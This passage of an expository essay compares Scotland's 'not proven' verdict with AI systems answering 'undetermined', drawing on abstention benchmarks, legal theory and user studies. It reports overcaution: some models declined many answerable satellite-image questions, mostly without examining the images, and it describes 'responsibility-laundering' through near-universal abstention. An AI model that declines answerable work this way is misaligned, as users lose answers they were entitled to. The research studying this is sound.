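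The trained component did not remain calibrated on a different set of questions, NQ-Open. With a threshold of 85 per cent, about a third of the answers it released were wrong, when at most 15 per cent should have been. The researchers used a program that graded by exact matching, so some answers marked wrong may have been right but worded differently. When one of their annotators reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT, 40 of the 62 that the program had marked wrong turned out to be right. The sample was not random, so this doesn't give the program's overall error rate. Even after correcting the grades of the reviewed answers, the researchers could not show that the component did better on NQ-Open than abstaining every time.

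### Testing for too much or too little abstention

A model can raise its accuracy by answering only the easiest questions, so testers should report coverage alongside accuracy. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. The prompt set a threshold of 50 per cent and told the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain". They answered 7 per cent of 500 factual questions, with an accuracy of 82 per cent. Moon then used a filter based on the models' corrected confidence, which released 46 per cent of answers with an accuracy of 71 per cent. Despite its lower accuracy, the filter released about 33 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 6 when the models chose for themselves.

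Testers can also use the best-guess method from survey research. At the same threshold, one version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of the 500 questions. When it had to answer those 483, it was right 32 per cent of the time, so abstaining on all of them was better than answering them all. Some of the abstentions may still have been mistakes, because an average of 32 per cent can include some answers that are 90 per cent likely to be right and many that are almost certainly wrong. Testers need to sort the forced answers by confidence to see whether any group of them was accurate enough to exceed the threshold.

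Another check is to change the threshold. A model that follows the threshold should abstain more as it rises, and should never answer a question that it declined at a lower threshold. Moon found that offering the words "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent when the threshold was 75 per cent. With those words in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without them, one version's decisions were inconsistent across thresholds on 40 per cent of questions. For these models, an abstention doesn't show that confidence was below the stated threshold. They had at most 8 billion parameters, but abstention also barely changed with the threshold in eight other open models of up to 32 billion. Four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, though at 75 and 90 per cent they scored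 worse than they would have by always abstaining.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions about findings in Arctic research and tested newer models on two versions of each. The first version offered the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". The second replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. A model that recognises a right answer should abstain much more often on the second version.

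Across eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. ChatGPT Astra had the largest increase, 11 points, but it had already abstained 63 per cent of the time when the right answer was available. Two other ChatGPT models almost never abstained when it was available. Astra also had the best overall score, 54 per cent. Always abstaining would have scored 50 per cent, since it was correct in half the cases.

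Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first version as false. That may be unfair, because the questions concern findings from individual papers, which the models couldn't look up. A model that doesn't know the finding has a good reason to abstain even when the right answer is on the list. Forcing Astra to answer would show whether it was too cautious or would only have been guessing.

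### "Inconclusive" in firearms examination

Forensic scientists have also disagreed about how to count undecided answers. Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether they came from the same gun, and may call a comparison inconclusive. Suppose examiners compare 100 pairs that came from different guns. They correctly rule out a match for 65, wrongly declare a match for one and call 34 inconclusive. Their error rate is 1 per cent if inconclusive findings count as correct, 1.5 per cent if the study leaves them out, and 35 per cent if they count as errors.

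Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that a firearms examiner's inconclusive finding can be an error if the marks were clear enough to decide, and that studies that never counted such findings as errors made examiners look more accurate than they were. Critics replied that an examiner who reports an inconclusive finding makes no claim about which gun was used, so the finding can't be false in the way a declared match can. Both arguments have some force, and it seems best to report the numbers of correct, incorrect and inconclusive findings instead of a single error rate.

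AI testers may not agree on which replies are abstentions. Moon graded one model's replies by two methods and got abstention rates of 20 per cent and 1 per cent. The methods differed largely in whether they counted replies that failed to give an answer without openly declining to.

### Questions that have no answer

Testers can avoid part of this dispute by writing questions for which "undetermined" is the correct answer. AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, is a good starting point. Its 20 question sets cover unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing details and unclear requests. For some sets, the researchers took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything except the final question. They also kept the original problems, so a model can't do well by abstaining on everything.

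The evaluation uses two measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, so it is low if the model abstains too little. Precision is the share of abstentions that are on unanswerable questions, so it is low if the model abstains too much. Another language model judges whether each reply is an abstention, and it agreed with human judgements 88 per cent of the time.

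One of the original 2025 results has held up, though they are now mainly of historical interest. Training two models to reason at length before answering cut their abstention by an average of 24 per cent, even on mathematics. The models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning, then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models could internally represent that a problem was unsolvable, yet still not abstain. More recently, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared open models from six families and found that the reasoning versions still abstained less well than the ordinary ones. A model that gives a definite answer may therefore still have detected a problem with the question.

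In May 2026, Pan and colleagues ran AbstentionBench on three fairly recent commercial models. Wizwand lists the scores in *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* (2026) and on its pages for FreshQA, QAQA and Known Unknowns. The table gives recall.

| Unanswerable questions | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known answer | 96% | 100% | 83% |
| Mathematics with missing facts | 68% | 62% | 62% |
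| False premise | 59% | 56% | 67% |
| Outdated information | 36% | 73% | 20% |

All three models abstained on most questions that nobody can answer, but they answered about a third of the mathematics problems that lacked necessary facts. None abstained on a solvable problem in that set, so they erred only by abstaining too little. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 23 to 56 unanswerable questions per set, so small differences are meaningless. The last row is also hard to interpret, because whether a model should abstain depends on whether the answer changed after its training data ended. A model with newer data may be right to answer.

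Some newer models have the opposite problem. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models as agents that use software tools to answer questions about changes in satellite images. Twelve questions could not be answered from the evidence, and each model attempted each of them three times, for 36 runs per model. The table compares these with answerable questions that asked the model to recognise something in the images.

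| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained on answerable recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 of 36 | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 39% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 of 36 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 | 4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0% |

A test with only unanswerable questions would have ranked the first three models highest. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did almost as well on those questions and rarely declined answerable ones, so models did not need to abstain often to recognise weak evidence.

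The run records also show that when the first three models declined a recognition question, they had typically used a tool only two or three times, compared with five to ten times when they answered. In at least 86 per cent of the cases where they declined, they had not looked at an image. Most of these abstentions therefore reveal little about how strong the evidence was, because the model stopped before examining it.

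## What an undecided answer should assert

Scots law never settled what a jury meant by "not proven". *Overcoming the Opposition to a Third Verdict* (Phalen, 2018) gives two American examples of similar words used with different meanings. The jury that tried Aaron Burr, a former vice-president, for treason in 1807 was commenting on the evidence when it announced that he was "not proved to be guilty under the indictment", which the judge recorded as not guilty. Nearly 200 years later, Senator Arlen Specter was complaining about the inquiry when he voted "not proven" at President Clinton's impeachment trial. Because the Senate had refused to hear live testimony, he called it "a trial on which you can't really come to a verdict".

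An AI system's answer of "undetermined" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the evidence is evenly balanced, that the claim is probably true but unproved, or that the system didn't search thoroughly.

### Rival readings of "not proven"

Two Victorian lawyers disagreed about "not proven", mainly because they disagreed about what "not guilty" meant. A. V. Dicey thought it meant more in Scotland than in England. An English jury had to return "not guilty" whenever it doubted the accused's guilt, but a Scottish jury could return "not proven" instead. A Scottish jury that chose "not guilty" was therefore declaring that it believed the accused was innocent. "Not proven" covered every case in which the jury was convinced of neither guilt nor innocence.

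William Forsyth thought "not guilty" meant in both countries that the prosecution had not proved its case. That left "not proven" for cases that came close to proof. Forsyth doubted that anyone acquitted this way could "hold up his head amongst his fellow-men".

The philosopher Larry Laudan offers a reading closer to Forsyth's. Laudan (2010), in *Need verdicts come in pairs?*, conjectures that "not guilty" applied when innocence was more likely than guilt, so that "not proven" meant a probability of guilt between 50 and about 95 per cent. He found one judicial hint about the difference in *Larkin v HM Advocate* (1993), where appeal judges approved a direction that jurors should choose "not proven" if the charges weren't fully proved but "not guilty" might "stick in their throat". Laudan (2016), in *‘Not Guilty’*, goes further and treats the verdict as a warning to the public that the accused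 was probably the culprit. But judges didn't tell juries that the verdict carried this warning, so the public could not rely on it.

Whiteley (2024), in *The Three-Verdict Problem*, argues that the dispute is now harder to settle because Dicey and Forsyth agreed on what "guilty" meant, while modern scholars have four competing theories. On the first, jurors should convict if the probability of guilt is above a high threshold, such as 95 per cent. On the second, they must fully believe that the accused did it, with no conscious estimate below 100 per cent. On the third, they compare the two sides' stories and, in one version, convict only if the prosecution's story is plausible and no innocent explanation is. On the fourth, they must know, not just believe, that guilt is highly probable. Combining each theory with Dicey's view or Forsyth's gives eight possible meanings of "not proven".

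### Testing the readings on one theft

Whiteley uses an imaginary theft to test theories of guilt. While a guard is out of the room, 24 of the 25 visitors to an art gallery steal a painting together, and the other tries to stop them. The only witnesses are watching through frosted glass and can't tell anyone apart. If a prosecutor charges one visitor at random, there is a 96 per cent chance that this person is a thief.

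Changing the number of thieves shows where the readings differ. The table uses Whiteley's illustrative boundaries. "Guilty" starts at 95 per cent, while "not guilty" extends up to 5 per cent on Dicey's reading and up to 70 per cent on Forsyth's.

| Thieves among the 25 | Chance of guilt | Dicey, by probability | Forsyth, by probability | Laudan | Dicey, by full belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 96% | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Not proven |
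| 20 | 80% | Not proven | Not proven | Not proven | Not proven |
| 15 | 60% | Not proven | Not guilty | Not proven | Not proven |
| 8 | 32% | Not proven | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not proven |
| 1 | 4% | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not proven |

In the first row, the three readings based on probability lead to a conviction, although nothing distinguishes the accused from the one innocent visitor. According to Whiteley, most scholars find such a conviction unacceptable, and many have concluded that a guilty verdict needs more than a high probability of guilt.

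Whiteley prefers the reading in the last column. Jurors should say "guilty" if they believe the accused did it, "not guilty" if they believe the accused didn't, and "not proven" if they believe neither. This avoids having to explain why a person should go to prison at a 95 per cent probability of guilt but go free at 94. "Not proven" also doesn't indicate which side is more likely to be right.

A full belief is one that a person takes as true without consciously estimating the odds. One objection is that nobody can be completely certain of anything, even that it is raining outside. Whiteley replies that people rarely calculate such things. People have to take some things as true to function, because to estimate the chance that the rain is a hoax, you would first have to estimate how reliable your memory is, and so on without end.

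That seems right about everyday beliefs, but it makes the boundary between the verdicts less clear than it looks. Whiteley accepts that people's willingness to form a full belief depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. Two jurors could therefore agree about the evidence and still differ on whether they fully believed the defendant was guilty. The reading also fits awkwardly with the judge's instruction to the mock jurors in 2019 that proof beyond reasonable doubt is less than certainty. A juror who consciously put the chance of guilt at 98 per cent might reasonably convict after hearing that, but on Whiteley's reading she should not.

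The last row is also uncomfortable, because a visitor with a 4 per cent chance of being the thief gets the same verdict as one with a 96 per cent chance. The first visitor cannot get a "not guilty" verdict because the only evidence is statistical. Whiteley's reading is a good guide for anyone designing a third verdict, but he acknowledges that it may not describe how Scottish juries used theirs.

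### Verdicts that separate innocence from lack of proof

Some American scholars wanted to add verdicts at a time when many Scots wanted to abolish "not proven". In 2005, Samuel Bray proposed letting American juries return that verdict. In a passage that Laudan quotes, Bray argues that employers, neighbours and relatives want to know whether an acquitted person is dangerous, and that innocent people want them to be able to tell. Laudan compares the usual two-verdict system to a furniture salesman who has measured a chair but will tell the customer only that it fits through the door.

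Laudan's own scheme has four verdicts.

| Verdict | When the jury returns it | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | The state proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Possible prison sentence |
| Probably guilty | The state shows that guilt is more likely than not | Unsupervised probation, and a retrial if new evidence appears |
| Probably innocent | Neither side proves what it has to | No record of the arrest or trial |
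| Innocent | The defendant gives clear and convincing evidence of innocence | No record, and the state pays the defence costs |

To show that these standards were consistent, he scored how bad each kind of mistake would be and calculated the thresholds from those scores. The thresholds were a 96 per cent probability of guilt for "guilty", a 50 per cent probability of guilt for "probably guilty", and a 67 per cent probability of innocence for "innocent".

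The second verdict is the weak point of Laudan's scheme. If 100 defendants each had a 60 per cent chance of being guilty, about 40 innocent people would be on probation, whereas an ordinary jury that followed its directions would acquit all 100. Laudan ranks putting an innocent person on probation as the second least serious of six mistakes. The pooled mock trials have since shown that extra verdicts draw jurors away from convicting, a fear Laudan had dismissed on the basis of Smithson's 2007 experiments. He called his scheme "a shot in the dark", and its main value is to show how much a middle verdict could do if it had legal consequences.

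A more modest proposal keeps the ordinary acquittal and lets the accused ask for a separate finding of innocence. In California, an acquitted person can petition for a declaration of "factual innocence", which Chalmers and colleagues say brings a right to compensation. The standard is very high, requiring that no reasonable person could still have an honest and strong suspicion of guilt. Few people seem to apply. Andrew Leipold, another American scholar, suggested requiring only that innocence be more likely than guilt, but Laudan objects that this would clear people who might well have committed the crime.

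Italy and Israel have each used two kinds of acquittal, independently of Scotland. Italian law distinguished a full acquittal from an acquittal "for lack of evidence" until a new code of criminal procedure ended the distinction in the late 1980s. Israel still distinguishes a full acquittal from one based on doubt. Judges in both countries give written reasons, so they can explain what they doubted. Scottish juries gave no reasons, so the public had only the words "not proven" to interpret.

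### "Proven" and "not proven" only

Curley, Munro and colleagues (2021), in *Informing reform*, surveyed 78 Scottish legal professionals, who on average ranked "proven" and "not proven" first, the existing three verdicts second, and "guilty" and "not guilty" last. The lead was narrow, with 30 people preferring "proven" and "not proven" and 28 preferring the existing verdicts. The researchers recruited partly through Twitter and reached fewer than 1 per cent of Scotland's legal professionals, so the survey is only a rough guide to the profession's views.

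The answers also show why the lawyers liked the phrase. When the researchers asked what "not proven" meant, 53 of the 78 said the case had not been proved beyond reasonable doubt. That is the legal test for any acquittal, so to these lawyers "not proven" was a more accurate name for "not guilty".

Thomas Ross, the defence advocate who had disputed the figures on rape trials, argued in Scottish Legal News' *Lawyers oppose abolition of 'not proven' verdict* that there was no need for a third answer to the question of whether the prosecution has proved guilt. Scotland's senior judges held the same view. Under his plan, the jury would say "proven" or "not proven" and the court would then record "guilty" or "not guilty". This would divide the work between jury and court much as the 17th-century special verdicts did, except that the jury would decide the whole charge. There would be only one kind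 of acquittal, so no acquitted person would receive an inferior one.

Supporters of these verdicts also say that a court should decide whether the prosecution has proved a charge and leave moral judgement out of it. Summan, in *Fifty-three shades of grey*, replies that morality pervades the system anyway. In practice, the new words might also change outcomes as well as labels, since they roughly halved convictions in the 2022 mock trial. Nor would the plan help the innocent person Bray and Laudan had in mind, who wants more than a finding that the charge wasn't proved.

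### The mark on an acquitted person

Chalmers and colleagues object to any defined middle verdict because it would place an official stigma on someone the state had failed to convict. If "not guilty" meant innocent, "not proven" would mean that the jury was not convinced the accused was innocent, even though no accused person has to prove innocence.

Defenders of the verdict such as Lord McCluskey, a Scottish judge, answered that the presumption of innocence is only a rule about who must prove the case. Chalmers and colleagues think it also governs how the state treats people after an acquittal. The European Court of Human Rights has partly accepted this view. It found violations where national courts had refused acquitted people compensation or costs because the judges still suspected them. Chalmers and colleagues doubt that the European Court would have condemned "not proven", but only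 because the verdict had no official meaning and worked "by a nudge and a wink". Defining the verdict as probable guilt would have removed that protection. However, Italy's Supreme Court held in 1987 that the Italian acquittal for lack of evidence was compatible with the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights.

Laudan replies that an ordinary acquittal already leaves a stain on everyone who receives one, including people with strong evidence of innocence. A second kind of acquittal would reduce the stain for some people and increase it for others. Suppose courts acquit 100 people, 40 of whom are innocent. With only one kind of acquittal, an employer who knew these figures would give each person a 40 per cent chance of being innocent. Now suppose juries declare 30 of the 100 innocent and are right about 27. The employer's estimate would rise to 90 per cent for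 those 30 and fall to 19 per cent for the other 70, 13 of whom are innocent.

More information therefore helps 27 of the innocent people in this example, the group Laudan's argument is about. It harms the other 13, who may simply have been at home alone with no alibi. The objection is about them, and it seems stronger when the state itself applies the label, because they have no way to remove it.

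It is uncertain how much stigma the Scottish verdict caused. One MP who had defended clients in court said none of them had complained about a "not proven" verdict. But in 1952 an accused man appealed against his and had it changed to "not guilty".

### "No certificate, no verdict"

A chatbot that calls an accusation "undetermined" can leave someone under suspicion, as a "not proven" verdict can. *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) proposes a rule for what "undetermined" should mean in high-stakes uses such as elections, credit decisions and medical triage. Under this rule, an AI system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a "certificate", meaning grounds that outsiders can inspect and challenge. Otherwise it must answer "undetermined" and give the reason.

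The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement is neither true nor false until someone has proved or refuted it. Most mathematicians would say that the digit 7 either appears infinitely often in the decimals of pi or does not, but Brouwer would not say so without a way to show which. Jülich does not extend this to truth in general. A politician either took a bribe or didn't, whether or not anyone can prove it, and "undetermined" describes only what the system is entitled to say. Like "not proven" on Whiteley's reading, it does not indicate which answer is more likely.

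A certificate states the claim, evidence, assumptions, date, sources and the range of questions it covers. An auditor must be able to check it without relying on the developer's word.

A confidence threshold instead compares the model's own estimate with a number. With a threshold of 95 per cent, a model could name any of the 25 gallery visitors as a thief. Under the certificate rule, it would need evidence about that particular visitor, unless the published standard accepted statistics alone. A signed entry in an official register, however, may be enough to support an answer without any calculation of confidence.

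Developers can also move a confidence threshold whenever they want more answers or fewer errors. Jülich argues that they cannot adjust "undetermined" in this way once the standard, the scope and the computing budget are fixed. If a system answered every question in its scope with yes or no and a valid certificate, anyone could settle those questions by running the system and checking the certificates. If some of the questions cannot be settled that way, the system must either answer without valid grounds or have a third answer.

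This argument doesn't apply to a criminal court with two verdicts, because only "guilty" needs proof. Jülich's rule requires grounds for "no" as well as for "yes", so the answer is "undetermined" when there are grounds for neither.

### A minister accused of corruption

Jülich's main example is a fictional energy minister suspected of leasing out oil reserves in return for bribes. A chatbot scores how strongly the public record supports the allegation, from 0 to 1, and the published standard requires 0.7. The chatbot has to produce a range that an auditor can verify, rather than a single score.

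| Public record | Range of the score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports and anonymous allegations | 0.42 to 0.81 | Undetermined |
| Official inquiry finds that the minister took payments | 0.76 to 0.84 | Asserted |
| Alternatively, inquiry and courts clear the minister | 0.12 to 0.29 | Denied |

An ordinary system might give the early reports a single score of 0.73 and say that the minister was probably corrupt. A system following Jülich's rule must withhold judgement, because its range includes scores above and below 0.7. It would explain that there are serious allegations but no completed investigation, and it could list evidence that would change its answer, such as audited contracts or sworn testimony. The answer would then change because new evidence had entered the public record, not because the model had become more confident.

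The example also exposes a flaw in Jülich's formula, which gives the answer "denied" whenever the whole range is below 0.7. A range of 0.55 to 0.65 would qualify, even though the evidence leans towards corruption. The system would be denying only that the allegation meets the standard, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the minister is innocent. Dicey and Forsyth disagreed about this ambiguity in "not guilty". A second threshold would remove the ambiguity. For example, the system could deny the allegation only if the whole range was below 0.3, and call everything in between undetermined.

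The ranges are also a problem because, as Jülich acknowledges, strict mathematical bounds become too wide to be useful in large language models. Jülich suggests statistical substitutes such as conformal prediction, which produces a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate across similar cases. But like the statistic in the gallery example, that rate describes a group of cases rather than the one being decided. With such substitutes, the main difference between the rule and a well-calibrated threshold is that the rule also requires public evidence and an outside check, which may be the most useful parts of the proposal.

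### Who sets the standard

Jülich leaves the standard of evidence and the threshold to public authorities in each field, or to regulated organisations that keep records of their decisions. The model does not choose them. An advantage is that people can object to a published threshold, which they can't do if it is hidden inside a model.

The choice of threshold can change the chatbot's answer even when the evidence stays the same. After the inquiry, the minister's range was 0.76 to 0.84. The chatbot would assert the allegation with a threshold of 0.7, answer "undetermined" with 0.8, and deny the allegation with 0.85. A government that set the threshold could protect its own ministers by raising it. Jülich accepts that agreeing on a threshold in a deeply divided society may be as hard as aligning AI with human values.

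### Keeping "undetermined" from becoming routine

The rule forbids unsupported answers but does not by itself require a system to try hard to find support. A developer could set the computing budget close to zero, let the system answer "undetermined" to almost everything, and still comply. Jülich calls this danger "responsibility-laundering" and wants developers to fix the budget and other settings in advance and outside auditors to check them.

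Every "undetermined" must also come with one of four reasons: the public evidence is insufficient, the question or its sources fall outside the agreed scope, the model's range doesn't settle the matter, or the system ran out of computing budget. The Burr jury's complaint would fit the first reason. Specter's fits none of them well, because the trial he complained about left out available evidence.

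An AI system can stop too early in the same way. The three models that declined EarthRecord questions without looking at an image would have had no basis for citing insufficient evidence. An auditor could check for this problem by rerunning a sample of undetermined answers with a larger budget. If many of them changed to a supported yes or no, the system had been stopping too early.

Some honest abstentions would still do harm. A system may have less data on some groups and so answer "undetermined" about them more often. If that answer delays a benefit claim, it can hurt the applicant almost as much as a refusal. Jülich therefore wants organisations to track how often each group gets this answer and guarantee a prompt route to human review. He also warns that people who keep getting "undetermined" may go back to a chatbot that answers everything.

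## How the public and AI users read an undecided answer

Most people who took part in Scottish jury research read "not proven" as "guilty, but nobody can prove it", although the law gave the verdict no such meaning. Users of AI systems may also read too much into an undecided answer. Researchers have studied how much users like such answers and whether they then follow the system's advice, but have rarely asked what users think the answers mean.

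### What mock jurors took the verdict to mean

In the 2019 Scottish Government study, 969 people, including a few spare jurors who did not deliberate, answered questions about the verdict after watching a filmed trial. The researchers asked which verdict a jury should return if it thinks the accused is guilty but the evidence does not prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Seventy per cent answered not proven and 12 per cent answered not guilty. Only 7 per cent gave the legally correct answer, that it did not matter which of the two the jury chose.

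Many also thought the two acquittals had different consequences. The rules on retrial were the same after both, but 41 per cent thought the accused could be tried again after a not proven verdict, and 23 per cent thought so after not guilty. Half of the participants had heard the judge's standard direction, which ruled out a second trial after either verdict. The study reports separate figures for that half, so the figures for the other half can be estimated from the totals.

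| Thought a retrial was possible | After not proven | After not guilty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 41% | 23% | 18 points |
| Heard the judge's direction | 26% | 20% | 6 points |
| Did not hear it | about 56% | about 26% | about 30 points |

One sentence from the judge therefore removed most, but not all, of the error. Some people may have known about the rare exceptions that allow a second trial, but anyone who saw a difference between the two verdicts was mistaken.

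The same sentence did not weaken the idea that not proven meant probable guilt. Among jurors who had three verdicts to choose from, and so had heard the direction, 77 per cent thought not proven was right for an accused person whom the jury believed guilty, compared with 63 per cent of those who had two. The judge had told jurors what effect the verdict would have but not what it meant, and having to choose between two acquittals probably encouraged them to find a difference.

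Jurors didn't reliably correct each other either. In five juries, someone wrongly said that a retrial was possible after a "not proven" verdict but not after a "not guilty" one. Other jurors corrected only one of these five people, and that person later repeated the mistake. In ten of the 32 juries that could choose between three verdicts, jurors suggested that "not proven" was for an accused person who had not proved his innocence, although the judge had told them that he did not have to prove it. Yet 51 per cent of all participants said they fully understood the verdict.

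### The accused and the complainer

Jurors occasionally mentioned stigma. The researchers counted seven such remarks, in six of the 32 juries. One juror said, "You walk away innocent, but everybody knows." Two jurors in the rape trial preferred not guilty because they did not want to imply that the accused had committed rape, while a third chose not proven to let him know that they doubted his story. They seem to have meant social rather than legal stigma. When the researchers asked jurors whether the accused would get a criminal record, 11 per cent said yes for not proven and 8 per cent for not guilty, but the difference was not statistically significant.

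People had some reason to infer something from a not proven verdict, given how jurors chose between the two acquittals, however unfair that was to any particular defendant. The inference has persisted since the verdict was abolished. In its 2026 poll, YouGov told readers that courts had typically used not proven to imply that the defendant was guilty.

Chalmers and colleagues found no robust evidence on how the not proven verdict affected acquitted people in the long run. Laudan's claim that ordinary acquittals also carry stigma has some support. North, Rentschler and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which participants could consider a person's criminal record when deciding whether to employ or invest in them. Participants discriminated against people with convictions and, to the researchers' surprise, also against people with acquittals. Some of the suspicion that followed a not proven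 verdict would therefore probably have followed a not guilty verdict too.

There is more evidence about complainers. For her 2020 report *Piecing Together Puzzles*, Vanessa Munro, one of the 2019 jury researchers, interviewed ten people whose cases had ended in not proven and held a group discussion with five. Most had reported a rape. Chalmers and colleagues compare what these people said with what mock jurors had hoped to convey to complainers through the verdict. One juror had favoured not proven because not guilty might imply that the complainer was lying.

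Many complainers took the verdict to mean that the jury had partly believed them, often because officials told them so, but this gave them little comfort. One compared it to getting 49 per cent in a test with a pass mark of 50, and said she would rather have got 10 per cent. Coming so close left complainers wondering what they could have done differently. Another said the verdict helped "momentarily", until she concluded that it had not affected the accused man's life.

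Complainers also wanted someone to explain the verdict. Some met prosecutors, who kept repeating that it was a full acquittal but didn't say how it differed from not guilty. A senior official told one complainer that "no one really knows what not proven means". That was a fair account of the law, but such unclear answers added to many complainers' impression that the justice system was ignoring them. Another complainer, quoted on Rape Crisis Scotland's campaign page, understood the jury to be saying "we didn't make a decision".

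All the complainers in Munro's research wanted to abolish the not proven verdict, and all thought it had made their recovery harder in ways that a not guilty verdict would not have. They accepted that they could not know how they would have felt about not guilty, and several said it would have been devastating. The group was small, and the research was supported by Rape Crisis Scotland, which campaigned against the not proven verdict but told Parliament that some survivors preferred it. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how a well-meant message could fail than of how often it did.

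### When an AI system answers but sounds unsure

An AI system can express doubt and still give an answer, which a jury could not do. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the system began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and got more answers right. They seem to have improved because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some.

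Kim and colleagues also tested impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but...". The effects went in the same direction as those of first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", but were weaker and not statistically significant. An "undetermined" answer describes the evidence, so it is closer to "it's not clear" than to "I'm not sure", and users may take it less seriously as a reason for caution. The experiment does not settle this, because the AI went on to give an answer in both versions.

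*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared many more phrases. Only 4 per cent of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 92 per cent for "I'm completely sure it's". The neutral "I would answer it's" got 68 per cent, more than the 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's", so people often relied on a plain answer that made no claim to certainty. The percentages are nearly all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

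In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether a worker in a puzzle game had correctly followed an instruction to place a piece. Most saw only the worker's messages, which differed in detail and in how much doubt they expressed.

| What people saw | Average rating of correctness (0–100) | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Generic message | 77.6 | 78% |
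| Detailed message | 67.3 | 57% |
| Hedged message | 56.1 | 36% |
| The puzzle board itself | 53.7 | 30% |
| Message hedged when measured uncertainty was high | 61.5 | 50% |

Hedged messages protected people against wrong moves almost as well as letting them see the board. They also helped people tell right moves from wrong ones. The last row comes from an exploratory group of 42 people, whose messages were hedged only when a measure of the system's uncertainty passed a threshold. These hedges worked less well, as we would expect if the measure missed some of the errors, since telling users about uncertainty helps only to the extent that the system's uncertainty matches its mistakes.

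Showing doubt in more detail does not necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, and half the answers were wrong. People saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, doubtful words highlighted in red, or no uncertainty information. Highlighting doubtful words made people agree with the AI more, perhaps because the other words looked safe. Scores for each step lowered people's confidence in their own answers but also made them less likely to search the web or open the links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, although the questions may have been too difficult for any display to help.

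### When an AI system gives no answer

An outright abstention is closer to not proven, and users dislike it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared AI responses. Each person saw either no refusals, two or four, and in every group half of the remaining responses were false. People rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5, and the reported differences imply averages of roughly 3.8 for right answers, 3.0 for wrong ones and 1.4 for refusals.

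People preferred wrong answers to refusals, although they recognised the wrong ones as less accurate. The researchers stress this contrast, which makes the users sound more careless than they were. On average, users rated the accuracy of right answers at about 3.9 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.1, so they thought many of the wrong answers might well be true. It is understandable to prefer a possibly true answer to none, particularly in a study where nothing depended on it, though a person choosing a drug dose might feel differently.

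People's overall opinion of the system was about the same whether it had refused none, two or four of the questions. After all 18 responses, they rated it on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and said whether they intended to use it in future. The main exception was people who strongly dislike uncertainty, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. They were also worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

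In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI adviser's abstentions affect how often people take its later advice. They gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions and an AI adviser. The adviser always made a recommendation to one group, but showed the other group "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people changed their choice to match it.

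| | Adviser always answered | Adviser sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| The 115 people who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among the less confident group was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was. Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts from becoming less willing to take advice, rather than making them more willing. When their first choice was wrong, experts whose adviser always answered took its advice 57 per cent of the time early on and 41 per cent later. Among those whose adviser abstained, the rate rose from 61 to 67 per cent.

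Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, since confident people have to reconcile each new recommendation with their own view. Self-rated experts did report less effort when the adviser sometimes abstained (2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that this lower effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 of the 15 percentage points. The rest is unexplained, and with only 115 self-rated experts, some of it may be chance.

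Abstaining did not make users trust the remaining answers more in either experiment. People in the study by Nahar and colleagues rated answers as equally accurate whether or not the system sometimes refused, and self-rated experts had no more confidence in the financial adviser that sometimes abstained. In theory, abstaining should increase trust, since a calibrated model that withholds its least certain answers is more accurate on the rest. But users were right not to trust these answers more, because the researchers had arranged for them to be equally good in both cases. Testing whether users would notice a real improvement would require a system that abstains when it is likely to be wrong.

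### A hint, a fault or a fact about the evidence

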